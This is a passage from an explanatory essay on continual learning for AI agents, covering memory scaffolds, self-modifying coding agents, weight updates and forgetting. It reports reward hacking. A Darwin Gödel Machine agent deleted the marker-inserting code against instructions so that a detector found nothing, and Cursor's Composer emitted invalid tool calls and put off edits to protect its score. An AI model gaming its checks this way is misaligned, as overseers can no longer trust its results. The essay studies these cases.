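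It has not disappeared, because a new construction within an existing field is a smaller advance than a new field. Moshkovitz could recognise the construction as an answer to a question that people had already posed in terms they understood. Nobody removed the relevant mathematics from the training data, so Byrnes's experiment has still not been done. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) describes an open letter that 28 Fields medallists wrote after an earlier OpenAI proof. They warned that using open problems as tests for AI could close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques or questions.

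Also, the model solved about 9% of the problems OpenAI posed, and the company has not said which ones the model failed to solve. Some of those may have been just too hard for a short attempt. Others may have required building up new ideas over a long time, which is where Byrnes would expect the model to fail. We would learn more about the model's limits from a list of the failures than from the successes.

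It is also unclear whether the model's weights stayed fixed over the whole period. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, OpenAI said in September that an internal model had resolved more than 100 open problems in less than a month of training. If the weights were still changing between problems, some of the gains came from those changes, though they were made by training before release.

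OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, is more directly relevant to long tasks. The Week's *Proof* reports that a swarm of 10,000 agents produced it in 88 hours. If every agent ran throughout, they did 880,000 hours of work, which would take one agent about 100 years. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* explains that dividing a task among many agents can get round the limits of one context window, since each agent needs to read only its own part and the messages it receives. A company can therefore buy a huge amount of work on one problem without waiting for an agent to learn.

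But a century of work in parallel is very different from six months in one job. A mathematical problem has a precise statement, the relevant literature is mostly public, and an agent can check its progress by reasoning. Patel's video editor depends on facts that nobody has written down, and learns whether a choice was good only when the audience reacts, which more agents cannot speed up. An office job also keeps changing, so a lesson from March may be wrong by June. By contrast, the Riemann hypothesis, which the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved in November working with Claude, has stayed the same since 1859.

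The proofs are therefore strong evidence against the second premise as it applies to difficult problems, but almost none against it as it applies to familiarity with a particular workplace. The ability to solve difficult problems may matter more for danger. An agent that can solve famous open problems in an afternoon could perhaps plan a serious cyberattack without months of experience. Long experience would matter more for harm that depends on knowing one organisation well, such as deceiving its staff or slowly gaining control of its systems.

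### Why companies would add it anyway

The fourth premise requires only that learning saves money or makes a better product, not that it is the only bottleneck. Herd notes that when an agent works out something difficult, its user would rather not pay for the same reasoning again or risk a failure the second time. Knoche imagines companies paying for a model continually trained on their code, internal documents and staff messages. A senior engineer can cost more than $200,000 a year, so a company could justify spending a lot on a model that knew it better than any employee.

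Language-model agents can already learn through notes. ChatGPT and Claude have memory features, and programmers routinely keep instruction files for coding agents. How much these improve an agent's work has to be measured, but companies evidently think they are worth having.

Updating weights separately for each customer is harder to justify commercially. Providers save money by processing many users' requests together on the same weights, and they would lose much of that saving if every user had separate weights. HunterJay adds that a customer would have to repeat the training whenever a better model came out. Providers also have a safety reason to hold back, because malicious users could easily teach racism to a model that learned from all its feedback, as Transformer points out. Knoche therefore expects the first uses to be those where many people share one set of updates. Cursor's Composer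 already works this way, with all its users' interactions feeding into one model.

### Forecasts and events so far

In 2025 and early 2026, several people predicted when continual learning would arrive. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, gives the most specific account. In it, leading models in early 2026 complete programming assignments that take hours but remain poor at long tasks in general, and by early 2027 the leading company updates its model's weights every day.

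| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Hours-long programming by early 2026; daily weight updates by early 2027 | The first part was about right; Cursor updates one coding model even faster, but the second part is not yet due |
| Patel, June 2025 | Even odds by 2032 that AI learns any white-collar job as easily as a person | Open |
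| Daniel Kokotajlo, an *AI 2027* author, June 2025 | Even odds of the same by the end of 2028 | Open |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, summer 2025 | Continual learning is less difficult than it seems | Too vague to score |
| Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, December 2025 | A satisfying solution in 2026 | Less than a month left; unmet if it means human-like learning |
| Mowshowitz, February 2026 | Skills and context clearly good enough within the year | Depends on what counts as good enough |

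Much of the disagreement is about what would count as success. Patel's standard is an agent that learns as naturally as a good employee, and nothing on the market meets it. Mowshowitz asks only for something good enough to be useful, and Ball thought he had seen that in February. Kokotajlo expects an earlier date than Patel because he thinks AI will soon do much of the research. The autumn's results make that more plausible, though proving theorems is different work from discovering a good learning method.

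Subramani, Arike and colleagues also surveyed AI safety researchers while preparing their essays on continual learning. They sent out a draft with questions, then published answers from nine people, four of them anonymous. Every question was optional, so six or seven people answered those on timing. The organisers call the survey fairly low-effort, and people who agree to comment on such essays are not a random sample of the field.

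Five of seven respondents put the chance of widespread learning agents within three years below 50%, and three of those put it below 30%. But four of six thought the first transformative AI would probably be a continual learner, and three of those put the chance above 70%. The survey defined transformative AI as AI that can do, by itself, the tasks that make up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages. The two results are compatible if transformative AI is more than three years away, or if a few companies have learning agents well before such agents become widespread.

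The lowest and highest answers to each forecasting question were 70 percentage points apart. The question wording probably explains some of this spread. The survey asked about agents that learn new abilities efficiently without forgetting old ones, and in two comments respondents took that to mean changes to the model's weights. One respondent gave a 40% chance that such agents would be widespread, but would have given about 65% for working prototypes held back by cost, reliability or security. Another expected the agents to take 10 to 15 years. A third suggested that the technology might be much closer than the essays assumed, because agents inside AI companies may already share a great deal through codebases and skill files.

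## How can an agent learn while its model stays fixed?

An agent with a fixed model can learn by writing things down and reading them again later. In the earlier notation, M stays the same while the update rule f changes the memory, the tools or the workflow. Most methods of this kind go through six steps, and each can go wrong:

1. Act. The agent attempts a task while the scaffold keeps a record.
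2. Judge. A test, a person or a second call to the model decides whether the attempt succeeded. If the verdict is wrong, the agent learns the wrong thing.
3. Draw a lesson. The model reads the record and writes down what to do differently next time. It may blame the wrong action or make the lesson too broad.
4. Store. The scaffold saves the lesson. If it also shortens older lessons to save space, details disappear.
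5. Retrieve. When a new task begins, the scaffold picks out the lessons that seem to bear on it and puts them in the context window. It can miss the right one or fetch a wrong one.
6. Apply. The model reads the lesson and acts on it. It may also ignore it, or follow it where it doesn't hold.

Suppose a coding agent has to lengthen a time limit in a company's payments service. It edits the settings file, but the tests still fail. After many attempts, it discovers that the service reads a generated copy of the file, which changes only when someone runs a rebuild command. Nobody had documented this. The agent runs the command, the tests pass, and it saves a lesson: "After editing a settings file, run the rebuild command, or the change will have no effect."

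The next day a user asks for another change to the same service. The scaffold fetches the lesson, and the agent finishes in minutes. A week later the agent is working on the company's website, where the rebuild command recreates the settings file from a template. The scaffold fetches the lesson again because this task also involves settings. The agent follows the lesson and overwrites its own edit.

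The third step went wrong because the lesson left out which project it came from and why the command was necessary. If the lesson had included the reason, the agent could have checked whether the website worked the same way. But after one experience, the agent couldn't know which other services the rule applied to. If nine other services at the company worked like the payments service, an agent that restricted the lesson to payments would have to rediscover the rule for each of them.

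### How the scaffold chooses what to retrieve

The usual method is the similarity search that BabyAGI used. The scaffold compares the list of numbers for each stored text, called its embedding, with the embedding of the current task, by measuring how closely the two lists a and b point in the same direction:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

A value near 1 means the texts are about nearly the same subject. The scaffold selects the few texts with the highest scores. But similarity of subject is a poor guide to whether a lesson applies, and in the example the website task closely resembles the payments task.

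*Generative Agents* (2023), which describes a simulated village of language-model characters, added two more considerations:

score = α₁ × recency + α₂ × importance + α₃ × relevance.

Relevance is the similarity just described. Recency shrinks by 0.5% for every hour of game time since the scaffold last retrieved the memory, so it halves in just under six days. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the model gives each memory when it is first stored. The scaffold rescales all three scores to between 0 and 1 and adds them with equal weights. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), this method works well enough that most retrieval-based memory systems still use it.

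Adding the scores can let a trivial memory displace a useful one. Suppose an agent is about to change a time limit, and a month-old lesson on that subject scores 0.1 for recency, 0.6 for importance and 0.9 for relevance, a total of 1.6. A remark from this morning about the team's holidays might score 1.0, 0.3 and 0.4, a total of 1.7. If there is room for only one, the agent retrieves the remark instead of the lesson.

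### Three systems from spring 2023

Three projects appeared within about ten weeks of one another, around the time of Auto-GPT, and later systems borrow heavily from them.

In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), agents criticised their failed attempts in writing before trying again. One task was to examine a mug under a desk lamp, in a household that the agent explored through text commands. The agent picked up the mug, looked for a lamp and failed. It then wrote that it should have found the lamp first, and noted which desk the lamp was on. Its second attempt succeeded. Over 12 rounds, agents using this method solved 130 of 134 household tasks, while agents that simply tried again stopped improving after about six rounds.

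The results also depend on how well the agent's work is judged. On programming problems, the agent judged its work with tests it wrote itself. It scored 91% on one set of Python problems, where GPT-4 alone scored 80%, but on another set it scored 77%, slightly worse than GPT-4. On the first set, about 1% of the programs that passed the agent's own tests were wrong, compared with 16% on the second. On 50 hard problems in another language, self-criticism without tests lowered the score from 60% to 52%, because the agent couldn't tell when its program was already correct and kept editing it. A weaker model gained nothing from the method. On a simulated shopping site, the researchers stopped after four rounds because the agent wasn't improving.

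Reflexion is a narrow kind of learning. The agent kept at most three lessons and used them to retry the task that had produced them. A lesson about which desk the lamp is on, for example, would not help it in another house.

In *Generative Agents*, ChatGPT played 25 villagers for two simulated days, and the scaffold saved every event that each villager perceived. Two or three times a day, the model read a character's latest 100 memories, posed three questions about them and wrote general conclusions, citing particular memories as evidence. The scaffold saved these conclusions, called reflections, alongside the other memories, so later reflections could build on them. With only his raw memories, a character named Klaus chose to spend an hour with the neighbour he met most often, whom he barely knew, but when he also had reflections, he chose Maria, who shared his interest in research.

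One hundred people ranked the characters' answers to interview questions by how believable they were. Characters with the full memory ranked highest. They ranked lower when the researchers removed reflections, lower still without plans, and lowest without any memory. The ranking did not measure accuracy, and the characters made mistakes. One villager had heard who was running for mayor but said he hadn't been following the election. Another knew about the candidate but added that he would make an announcement the next day, which nobody had told her.

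*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) stored skills as programs instead of advice. Its agent played Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft better and better tools. GPT-4 proposed a task within the agent's reach, wrote a program to carry it out, and revised the program for up to four rounds using error messages and responses from the game. Once a separate call to GPT-4 judged the task complete, the scaffold saved the program with a description of what it did. For each new task, the scaffold fetched the five programs with the most relevant descriptions, and new programs could call old ones.

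The agent found 63 different items in 160 rounds, 3.3 times as many as the systems the researchers compared it with, which included a version of Auto-GPT. The skill library explains only part of that lead. The agent took an average of 29 rounds to make iron tools without the library and 21 with it, while Auto-GPT took 135. The library mattered more later in the game, when progress without it levelled off. Only the version with the library made a diamond tool, in one run out of three. When the researchers removed the check on whether a task was complete, the number of items fell by 73%.

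Unlike Reflexion's lessons, Voyager's programs were useful in a new setting. Auto-GPT failed all four test tasks in a new Minecraft world, but when the researchers gave it Voyager's library of programs, it completed three of the four at least once.

### Instruction files, playbooks and prompt optimisation

The forms in everyday use are simpler than Voyager. Coding agents read an instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md in Anthropic's Claude Code, at the start of every session. This avoids the retrieval problem, but every line takes up space in the context window, even when it is irrelevant to the task. A skill file holds a longer procedure, and the agent opens it only when a short description suggests that it applies. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* treats such files as one form of a broader principle, that an agent manages its own memory. Each project can have its own instruction file, which would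 have helped in the example. If the agent had saved its lesson in the payments project's file, it would not have seen the lesson while working on the website.

Files that agents maintain themselves tend to grow and need tidying. One option is to have the model rewrite the whole file after each task, but this can lose useful information. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this approach in which the notes had reached 18,282 tokens by step 60, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model condensed the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent had achieved with no notes.

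Their own method, ACE, keeps a "playbook" of separate entries and never rewrites the whole file. Each entry has a count of how often the agent has marked it as helpful or harmful. The same model plays three roles: the generator attempts the task and marks the entries that helped or misled it, the reflector works out the lessons, and the curator turns them into a few new entries. An ordinary program then adds these to the playbook and removes duplicates, so the model cannot condense everything at once.

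ACE raised the average score of an agent built on DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model, from 42% to 59% on tasks in simulated applications such as email. The agent still reached 57% when it learned without seeing correct answers, using signals such as whether its code ran. The gain depends on such signals. When the agent had to label figures in financial reports with no reliable way to check itself, learning as it went lowered its accuracy from 71% to 67%, though the playbook still helped with financial calculations.

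*Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) also improves the procedure for building the context. In training, it reached higher accuracy than ACE with 4.8 times fewer practice attempts. The contexts it produced ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens depending on the task, which suggests that no single length suits every task.

Prompt optimisation is a related technique that searches for better standing instructions. GEPA, a widely used optimiser, runs an agent on practice tasks and records its reasoning and tool calls. A model reads the records, identifies what went wrong and proposes new instructions. GEPA tests these and repeats the cycle. It keeps a varied group of good prompts, including some that are best on only some of the tasks, because one of those may lead to a prompt that outperforms the current overall best.

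In some settings GEPA has beaten reinforcement learning with up to 35 times fewer practice attempts. But it tends to produce short instructions, which can omit details an agent needs. In the ACE researchers' own comparison on simulated applications, GEPA raised the average score only from 42% to 46%. Prompt optimisation before release is part of product development. It becomes continual learning when the practice tasks come from the agent's work after release and the new instructions are used in its later work.

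### Agents that rewrite their own scaffold

A coding agent's scaffold is itself a program, so the agent can edit it. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) describes an agent, SICA, that repeatedly measured its performance and then revised its own code. At the ninth revision it wrote itself a tool that analyses a program's structure to find where something is defined. By the 14th revision it solved 53% of a selection of problems from SWE-bench Verified, up from 17% at the start. The benchmark consists of real faults and requests from open-source software projects.

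The improvement was uneven. Over the same period, the agent's score rose from 82% to 94% on a file-editing test, but only from 65% to 67% on competition-style programming. On a test of finding definitions in a large codebase, which the new tool was meant to help with, its score went from 35% to 34%.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025; a different group from the ACE researchers) describes a system that keeps a family tree of agents instead of a single line. The name refers to a theoretical machine that rewrites its code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the system tests each change.

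The experiment began with one deliberately simple agent that could run commands and overwrite whole files. In each of 80 rounds, the scaffold picked a parent from the archive of all working agents so far. OpenAI's o1 read a record of one of the parent's failures and proposed a general improvement, which the parent wrote into a copy of its own code. All the agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose weights never changed.

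The chance of picking an agent as parent was proportional to

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n),

where a is the share of test tasks it solved and n is the number of its working children. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and already has four children gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves only 30% but has no children gets 0.12, so it is slightly more likely to be chosen. The researchers wanted this because a mediocre agent can contain an idea that pays off several generations later.

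Each new agent first attempted 10 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, to check that it could still edit code. If it could, it attempted another 50. Agents that scored above 40% and ranked in the top two then attempted more, for a total of 200 tasks. The best agent solved 50%, compared with 20% for the original. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

The agents' inventions were sensible and familiar: viewing part of a file, replacing a single passage of text, and making several attempts and having a model choose the best. The final agent roughly matched the best human-designed, open-source agent that the benchmark's organisers had checked. On a second benchmark it clearly beat Aider, which programmers had developed for over a year. But *The End of Code Review* (2026) reports that the best systems had already passed 50% on SWE-bench Verified by late 2024, and passed 70% by late 2025.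 Much of the gain was therefore catching up from a weak start.

The researchers tested whether the agents' growing skill at modification mattered by running a version in which the original agent made every change. It reached 39%, so the growing skill accounts for a little over a third of the 30-point gain. A version that always built on the highest scorer, as SICA does, reached 40%, and one that always built on the latest agent reached 23%.

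Some of the improvements carried over to a different model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original scaffold solved 19% of the tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. But the scaffold that had evolved on the second benchmark gained only about one percentage point with each of two other models. A scaffold can apparently adapt to one model's weaknesses.

The researchers also found a case of reward hacking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out an imaginary tool call and its imaginary result instead of using the tool. In a separate run, the researchers rewarded agents for eliminating this behavior. Their scaffold inserted special markers whenever an agent really used a tool, so the same markers in the model's own text showed that it was imitating a tool call. One agent earned a perfect score after two modifications by deleting the code that inserted the markers, despite an instruction to leave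 them alone. The model then had no markers to imitate, so the detector found nothing even though the imaginary calls continued.

This happened even though the researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents. When they left the code visible, they saw more such cases. Another agent improved without cheating but scored lower, at 1.67 out of 2. Because the cheating agent's change was in readable code, the researchers could see exactly what it had done.

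### Successors in 2026

Newer systems change more of the process or do it faster. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive stayed fixed. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a system called Hyperagents can also edit its procedure for making modifications. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which decides where to continue its search partly by how well an agent's descendants perform. The survey also describes Live-SWE-agent, which writes new tools for itself during a task. This counts as continual learning only if the agent keeps the tools for later tasks.

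*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) brings together results on SWE-bench Verified or parts of it:

| System | What it changes | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|
| SICA | Its own code | 17% → 53% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own code | 20% → 50% |
| HarnessFix | The scaffold, guided by records of its work | 45.3% → 57.3% |
| MemCoder | A memory of past changes to the code | 68.4% → 77.8% |
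| Live-SWE-agent | Its tools, during the task | 70.6% → 75.4% |

The systems used different models and different selections of tasks, so these results do not rank them, but the gains are much smaller for agents that were already good. Many of the tests are also small. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (November 2026) uses 60 tasks from the newer SWE-bench Pro for its main comparison. With 60 tasks, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, which makes a small improvement hard to distinguish from luck.

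### What text is bad at

Retrieval can return only some of the memories an agent needs. In the simulated village, a character named Tom remembered that he meant to discuss the election at a Valentine's Day party, but the scaffold did not retrieve his memory of hearing about the party. He told an interviewer that he planned to discuss the election there, but also that he wasn't sure there was a party.

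If an agent condenses its notes to make room for new ones, it may start to behave differently on tasks it used to handle well. Inhar (2026), in *Agentic Memory Should Localize Compression*, calls this interference and measures it by how much an update changes the agent's choices. Inhar recommends dividing the memory into modules, so that an update affects only the tasks for which the scaffold retrieves the changed module. This depends on the scaffold continuing to pick the right module for each task.

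Lessons also go out of date. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service agent for a food-delivery company. The agent's skill files and procedures can change at any time, so a response that is correct under one version can be a mistake under the next. The system judges each failure against the policy in force when it happened. It also separates failures of the model from faults in a skill file or tool, which staff repair directly. An agent that only accumulates lessons has no such protection against outdated ones. The recency score in *Generative Agents* doesn't provide it, because the score depends on when the scaffold last retrieved a memory, not on when the agent wrote it. An outdated lesson therefore counts as recent as long as the scaffold keeps retrieving it.

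The most serious difficulty is new knowledge whose parts depend on one another. Suppose the payments agent has collected 400 lessons, and a change to refunds requires 12 of them together. A scaffold that fetches only the best five would miss at least seven of them. Loading all 400 would solve that, but the model would have to work out how they fit together every time, whereas an engineer who had maintained the service for a year would already know. Byrnes doubts that a fixed model can work this out when the underlying ideas are new to it.

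Storing knowledge as code avoids part of this problem. When one of Voyager's programs calls an older one, the computer runs the older program, and the model doesn't need to interpret its steps again. This works only for procedures that somebody can write out exactly. A program can rebuild the settings file, but much of what an experienced engineer knows is a matter of judgement, such as which parts of the payments service are fragile and which warnings are safe to ignore.

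## How can a model's weights be updated while it is in use?

An experienced engineer's sense of which warnings are safe to ignore is hard to write down in a note, but training might build it into a model's weights. Developers can update the weights after release with the same routine calculation they use to train the model beforehand. It is harder to preserve what the model already knows and to tell from ordinary use whether it performed well.

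### One gradient update

Training requires a number, called the loss, that measures how badly the model did. When a model learns from text, its loss on each token is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3, and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.7.

An algorithm then works out how steeply the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly. The list of these slopes is called the gradient. An update moves every weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

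new w = old w − η × (slope of the loss at the old w).

The learning rate η sets the size of each step. Training a large model repeats this calculation many times, each time for billions of weights.

Reinforcement learning has no correct next token to compare with, so it uses a score for what the model did. In one common method, GRPO, the model attempts the same task several times. Each attempt with reward R then gets an "advantage":

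A = (R − average R) / (standard deviation of R).

If one of four attempts succeeds and receives a reward of 1, its advantage is about 1.73, and each failure's advantage is about −0.58. The update makes the tokens in the successful attempt more likely and those in the failures less likely. If all four attempts fail, none is better than the others, so the model learns nothing from them.

### Why new learning erases old learning

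Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old abilities when a network trains on new material. Researchers first observed it more than 35 years ago in tiny networks, and Transformer reports some evidence that it may be worse in larger language models.

A model with a single weight w is enough to show the problem. Suppose its loss is (w − 1)² on task A and (w + 1)² on task B. Training on A brings w to 1, where the loss on A is zero. The developer then trains the model only on B, with a learning rate η of 0.1. The slope of B's loss is 2(w + 1), which is 4 at w = 1, so the first update moves w from 1 to 0.6.

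| Updates on task B | w | Loss on A | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 2.56 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 10 | −0.79 | 3.19 | 0.05 |
| Very many | −1 | 4 | 0 |

The loss on A rises from 0 to 4, and nothing in the calculation registers this, because the formula contains only B's loss.

The developer can add a penalty for moving away from the old weight, so that training minimises

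(w + 1)² + k(w − 1)².

The slope of this sum is zero when 2(w + 1) + 2k(w − 1) = 0, which gives

w = (k − 1) / (k + 1).

With k = 1, w is 0 and the loss is 1 on each task. With k = 3, w is 0.5, and the losses are 0.25 on A and 2.25 on B. No value of k brings both losses to zero, since one weight cannot be both 1 and −1. A real model has billions of weights, so some setting of them may well suit both tasks, but training on B alone would reach it only by chance.

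### What limits forgetting, and what it costs

The simplest remedy is replay, which mixes old training data with the new. In the example, training on equal amounts of A and B takes w to 0, the same compromise as k = 1. Replay takes extra computation and requires the old data, which a business that downloads an open model rarely has. The model can generate substitutes for the missing examples, but then it also trains on its own mistakes.

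Penalising change avoids the need for old data. The best-known version is elastic weight consolidation, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2017. As IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* explains, it slows changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks. The penalty for each weight is proportional to

Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²,

where wᵢ* is the weight's old value and Fᵢ estimates how much the old tasks depend on it. The developer has to store both numbers for every weight. The estimates become less reliable as the weights move, and strong protection leaves less room to learn, just as a large k leaves task B mostly unlearned.

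Another approach is to freeze the original weights and train a small addition. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a grid of weights W becomes W + BA, where B and A are much smaller grids. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, they contain 65,536 weights between them, about 0.4% as many. Removing BA restores the original model exactly.

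In the one-weight example, the developer could keep w at 1 and add −2 only during task B, which would bring both losses to zero. But this works only if the system can identify which task it is doing, and an agent's job may mix the two. Transformer compares LoRA to sticky notes in a cookbook, which are fine for adjusting recipes but could hardly turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

Sparse memory layers give the model a large table of slots and use only a few of them for each token. Training then changes only the slots that the new material activates much more than ordinary text does. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) taught a small model new facts and then retested it on older questions. Its score dropped by 89% when they trained all the weights, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse memory, although it learned the new facts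 about equally well each time. So LoRA alone may not prevent forgetting. But the sparse method requires memory layers, which most models lack, and learning facts is easier than learning to do a job.

### Where the learning signal comes from

Before release, developers can train a model on problems with known answers, but in real use the system has to infer from what happens next whether the agent did well.

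| Signal | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted edits | The user kept the agent's change | Users also keep faults they have not noticed |
| User corrections | Something was wrong, and sometimes how to fix it | The user may be mistaken, or want something harmful |
| An automatic judge | Another model thinks the task is complete | The agent may learn to produce errors the judge misses |
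| The agent's own tests | The work passes the checks the agent wrote | Weak tests pass bad work |

An automatic judge can look accurate and still provide poor feedback for training. *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (Xue, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge for agents that operate ordinary software by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. The judge compares the computer's state before and after the task, and must cite screenshots or actions as evidence for each requirement.

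On recorded attempts by OpenAI's o3, the judge's verdicts matched those of the benchmark's own checking program 89% of the time, but only 42% of the attempts it judged successful had actually succeeded. Because o3 seldom succeeded, the judge could reach high overall agreement by recognising the many failures. An agent trained on those verdicts would have received most of its rewards for failed attempts.

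The judge did much better on the agents that Xue and colleagues trained. People reviewed 288 of these agents' attempts and found that about 94% of those the judge marked as successful really were. A developer therefore needs to check a judge on the agent it will be used to train, and keep checking as the agent changes.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor's Composer is the clearest public example of a commercial model whose weights are updated based on how people use it. The company first tried this approach on Tab, its code autocomplete tool. According to RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day and learned from whether users accepted or rejected its suggestions.

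Cursor also trains its models in simulated programming environments, but a simulated user is harder to build than a simulated computer. Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model sometimes recognises a fake environment and tries tricks to raise its reward. Training on real use removes the mismatch between simulation and reality, but it means training the model on customers' work.

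Jackson and colleagues described the five-hour cycle in March 2026. Its speed matters because the training works best on data from the version of the model it is about to change. Training on older data is more likely to strengthen a habit past the point where it helps. The tests before each release include Cursor's own benchmark, CursorBench.

The gains were real but modest. Jackson and colleagues compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users:

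- the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often;
- users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages;
- delays fell by 10.3%.

These figures are not evidence that learning from use is the main source of Composer's ability. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training that model with further pre-training, followed by large-scale reinforcement learning. Cursor credits the improvements in Composer 2.5 to more training, harder simulated environments and new learning methods.

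Composer also learned to cheat. The training system originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, and the model began to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose, for illustration, that a success scores 1, a failure scores −1 and a discarded example scores 0. On a task with a 20% chance of success, an honest attempt would score 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, so training would favour the invalid call. The same would be true of any task where the chance of success is below one half. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures, which in this example would give them a score of −1, lower than the average for an honest attempt.

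In a subtler case, Composer put off risky edits by asking the user questions. Part of its score depended on the edits it made, and it lost nothing for code it did not write. Questions are often helpful, so each conversation could have looked normal on its own. Cursor changed the scoring after monitoring showed that the share of conversations with edits was falling. Jackson and colleagues say editing rates would otherwise have dropped steeply.

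They argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use, because customers notice when their work does not get done and each attempt to cheat becomes a bug report. This argument is convincing for faults that annoy people quickly. But Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If it writes a security flaw that nobody finds for a month, the edit will count as one the user kept.

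Because users share one model, this process mostly teaches the model what programmers in general want. Cursor is exploring versions for particular organisations, but its teams of agents still rely on notes for knowledge about a single project. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* describes a "field guide" that the agents maintain, which has a fixed length limit. Each new agent reads it at the start because the models' weights are frozen during the job.

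### Learning from what a user says

An accepted edit says little about why the user liked it, whereas a correction can contain the remedy. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL* (a different group from the Voyager researchers), use both kinds of information to train OpenClaw, a personal agent:

1. The user replies to something the agent did. A judge model reads the reply and votes several times on whether the action was good, bad or neither. The majority verdict becomes the score.
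2. If the reply explains what the agent should have done, such as checking a file first, the judge turns it into a short hint.
3. The system adds the hint to the original request and calculates how likely the model would now be to choose each token.
4. Training moves the model towards those probabilities when it sees the request without the hint.

The model learns to act as though it had received the advice. Meanwhile, the old version keeps serving users, and the system swaps in the new weights at set points.

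The test of this used a larger language model to simulate three users with different preferences. A student wanted homework answers that did not look AI-written, with no bold text or numbered lists. A teaching assistant wanted detailed grading of at least 100 tokens, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. The agent counted as having learned a preference once its first reply satisfied that preference in three sessions in a row, each time before the user mentioned it. The table gives the average number of sessions this took over five trials.

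| Method | All three users together | Each user separately |
|---|---|---|
| Weight updates from scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Weight updates from scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Mem0, a memory system | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee, another memory system | 14.9 | 15.1 |

The agent learned preferences faster by changing its weights than by keeping notes when the users shared one model, but not when each user had their own model. Wang and colleagues suspect that the three preferences are related, so that learning one helps with the others. The preferences were simple, and the model was small, with 4 billion weights. A stronger model could probably write down "no bold text" after one complaint, so the experiment is a limited guide to how the best agents should store preferences. It also measured how fast the agent learned a preference, but not what it forgot in the process.

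Another limit of user feedback is that the training rewards an agent for disguising a student's AI-written homework as readily as it does for writing friendly comments, though a school would probably object to the disguise.

The updates can also be unstable. In a related experiment on using tools, the model's answers grew longer during training, and by the end half of them hit the length limit. Capping the size of each correction reduced that share to a fifth.

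### Practising on unfamiliar software

An agent can also create its own practice. Xue and colleagues let computer-use agents explore a program and look through documents collected from the web. GPT-5 then wrote 256 tasks for each round of training. The agent attempted them and was then trained with a version of GRPO, using the judge's verdicts as rewards. After each round, GPT-5 replaced mastered tasks with harder ones and broke up the tasks the agent kept failing, since those would have taught it nothing.

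The main agent improved much more when it was given new tasks. Its success rate on Impress, a program for making slides, rose from 31% to 41% over three rounds. When it kept practising the first set of tasks for the same number of updates, its success rate peaked at 34% and then fell to 33%.

The researchers also trained the agent on several programs in turn. The table shows its success rates, in per cent.

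| Training so far | Impress (slides) | KAlgebra (mathematics) | Calc (spreadsheets) | Average of six programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.1 | 10.8 | 6.5 | 19.5 |
| Impress | 40.7 | 12.9 | 5.9 | 23.9 |
| Then KAlgebra | 36.7 | 18.3 | 6.8 | 25.1 |
| Then Calc | 33.9 | 16.1 | 6.6 | 25.9 |

The agent's average score rose at every stage, which supports Xue and colleagues' conclusion that the method avoids catastrophic forgetting. But by the end the agent had lost about 70% of what it had gained on Impress, and practicing on Calc had not made it better at Calc. A second agent, built on a different model, did better. After learning five programs it scored 37% on Impress, compared with a peak of 39%, and its average over the six programs rose from 22% to 32%.

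Training left about 80% of the weights practically unchanged. The researchers think this helps explain why the agents kept so many of their old skills, though they leave open why reinforcement learning changes so few weights.

The method could be most useful when software changes. A new version, operating system or screen resolution cut the original agents' success by up to 51%, and three rounds of practice recovered much of the loss, sometimes more than all of it. A company could have its agents practice whenever it updates a program, without waiting for users to complain. However, the agents remained far below human level and often repeated the same actions or stopped too early.

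### Research designs

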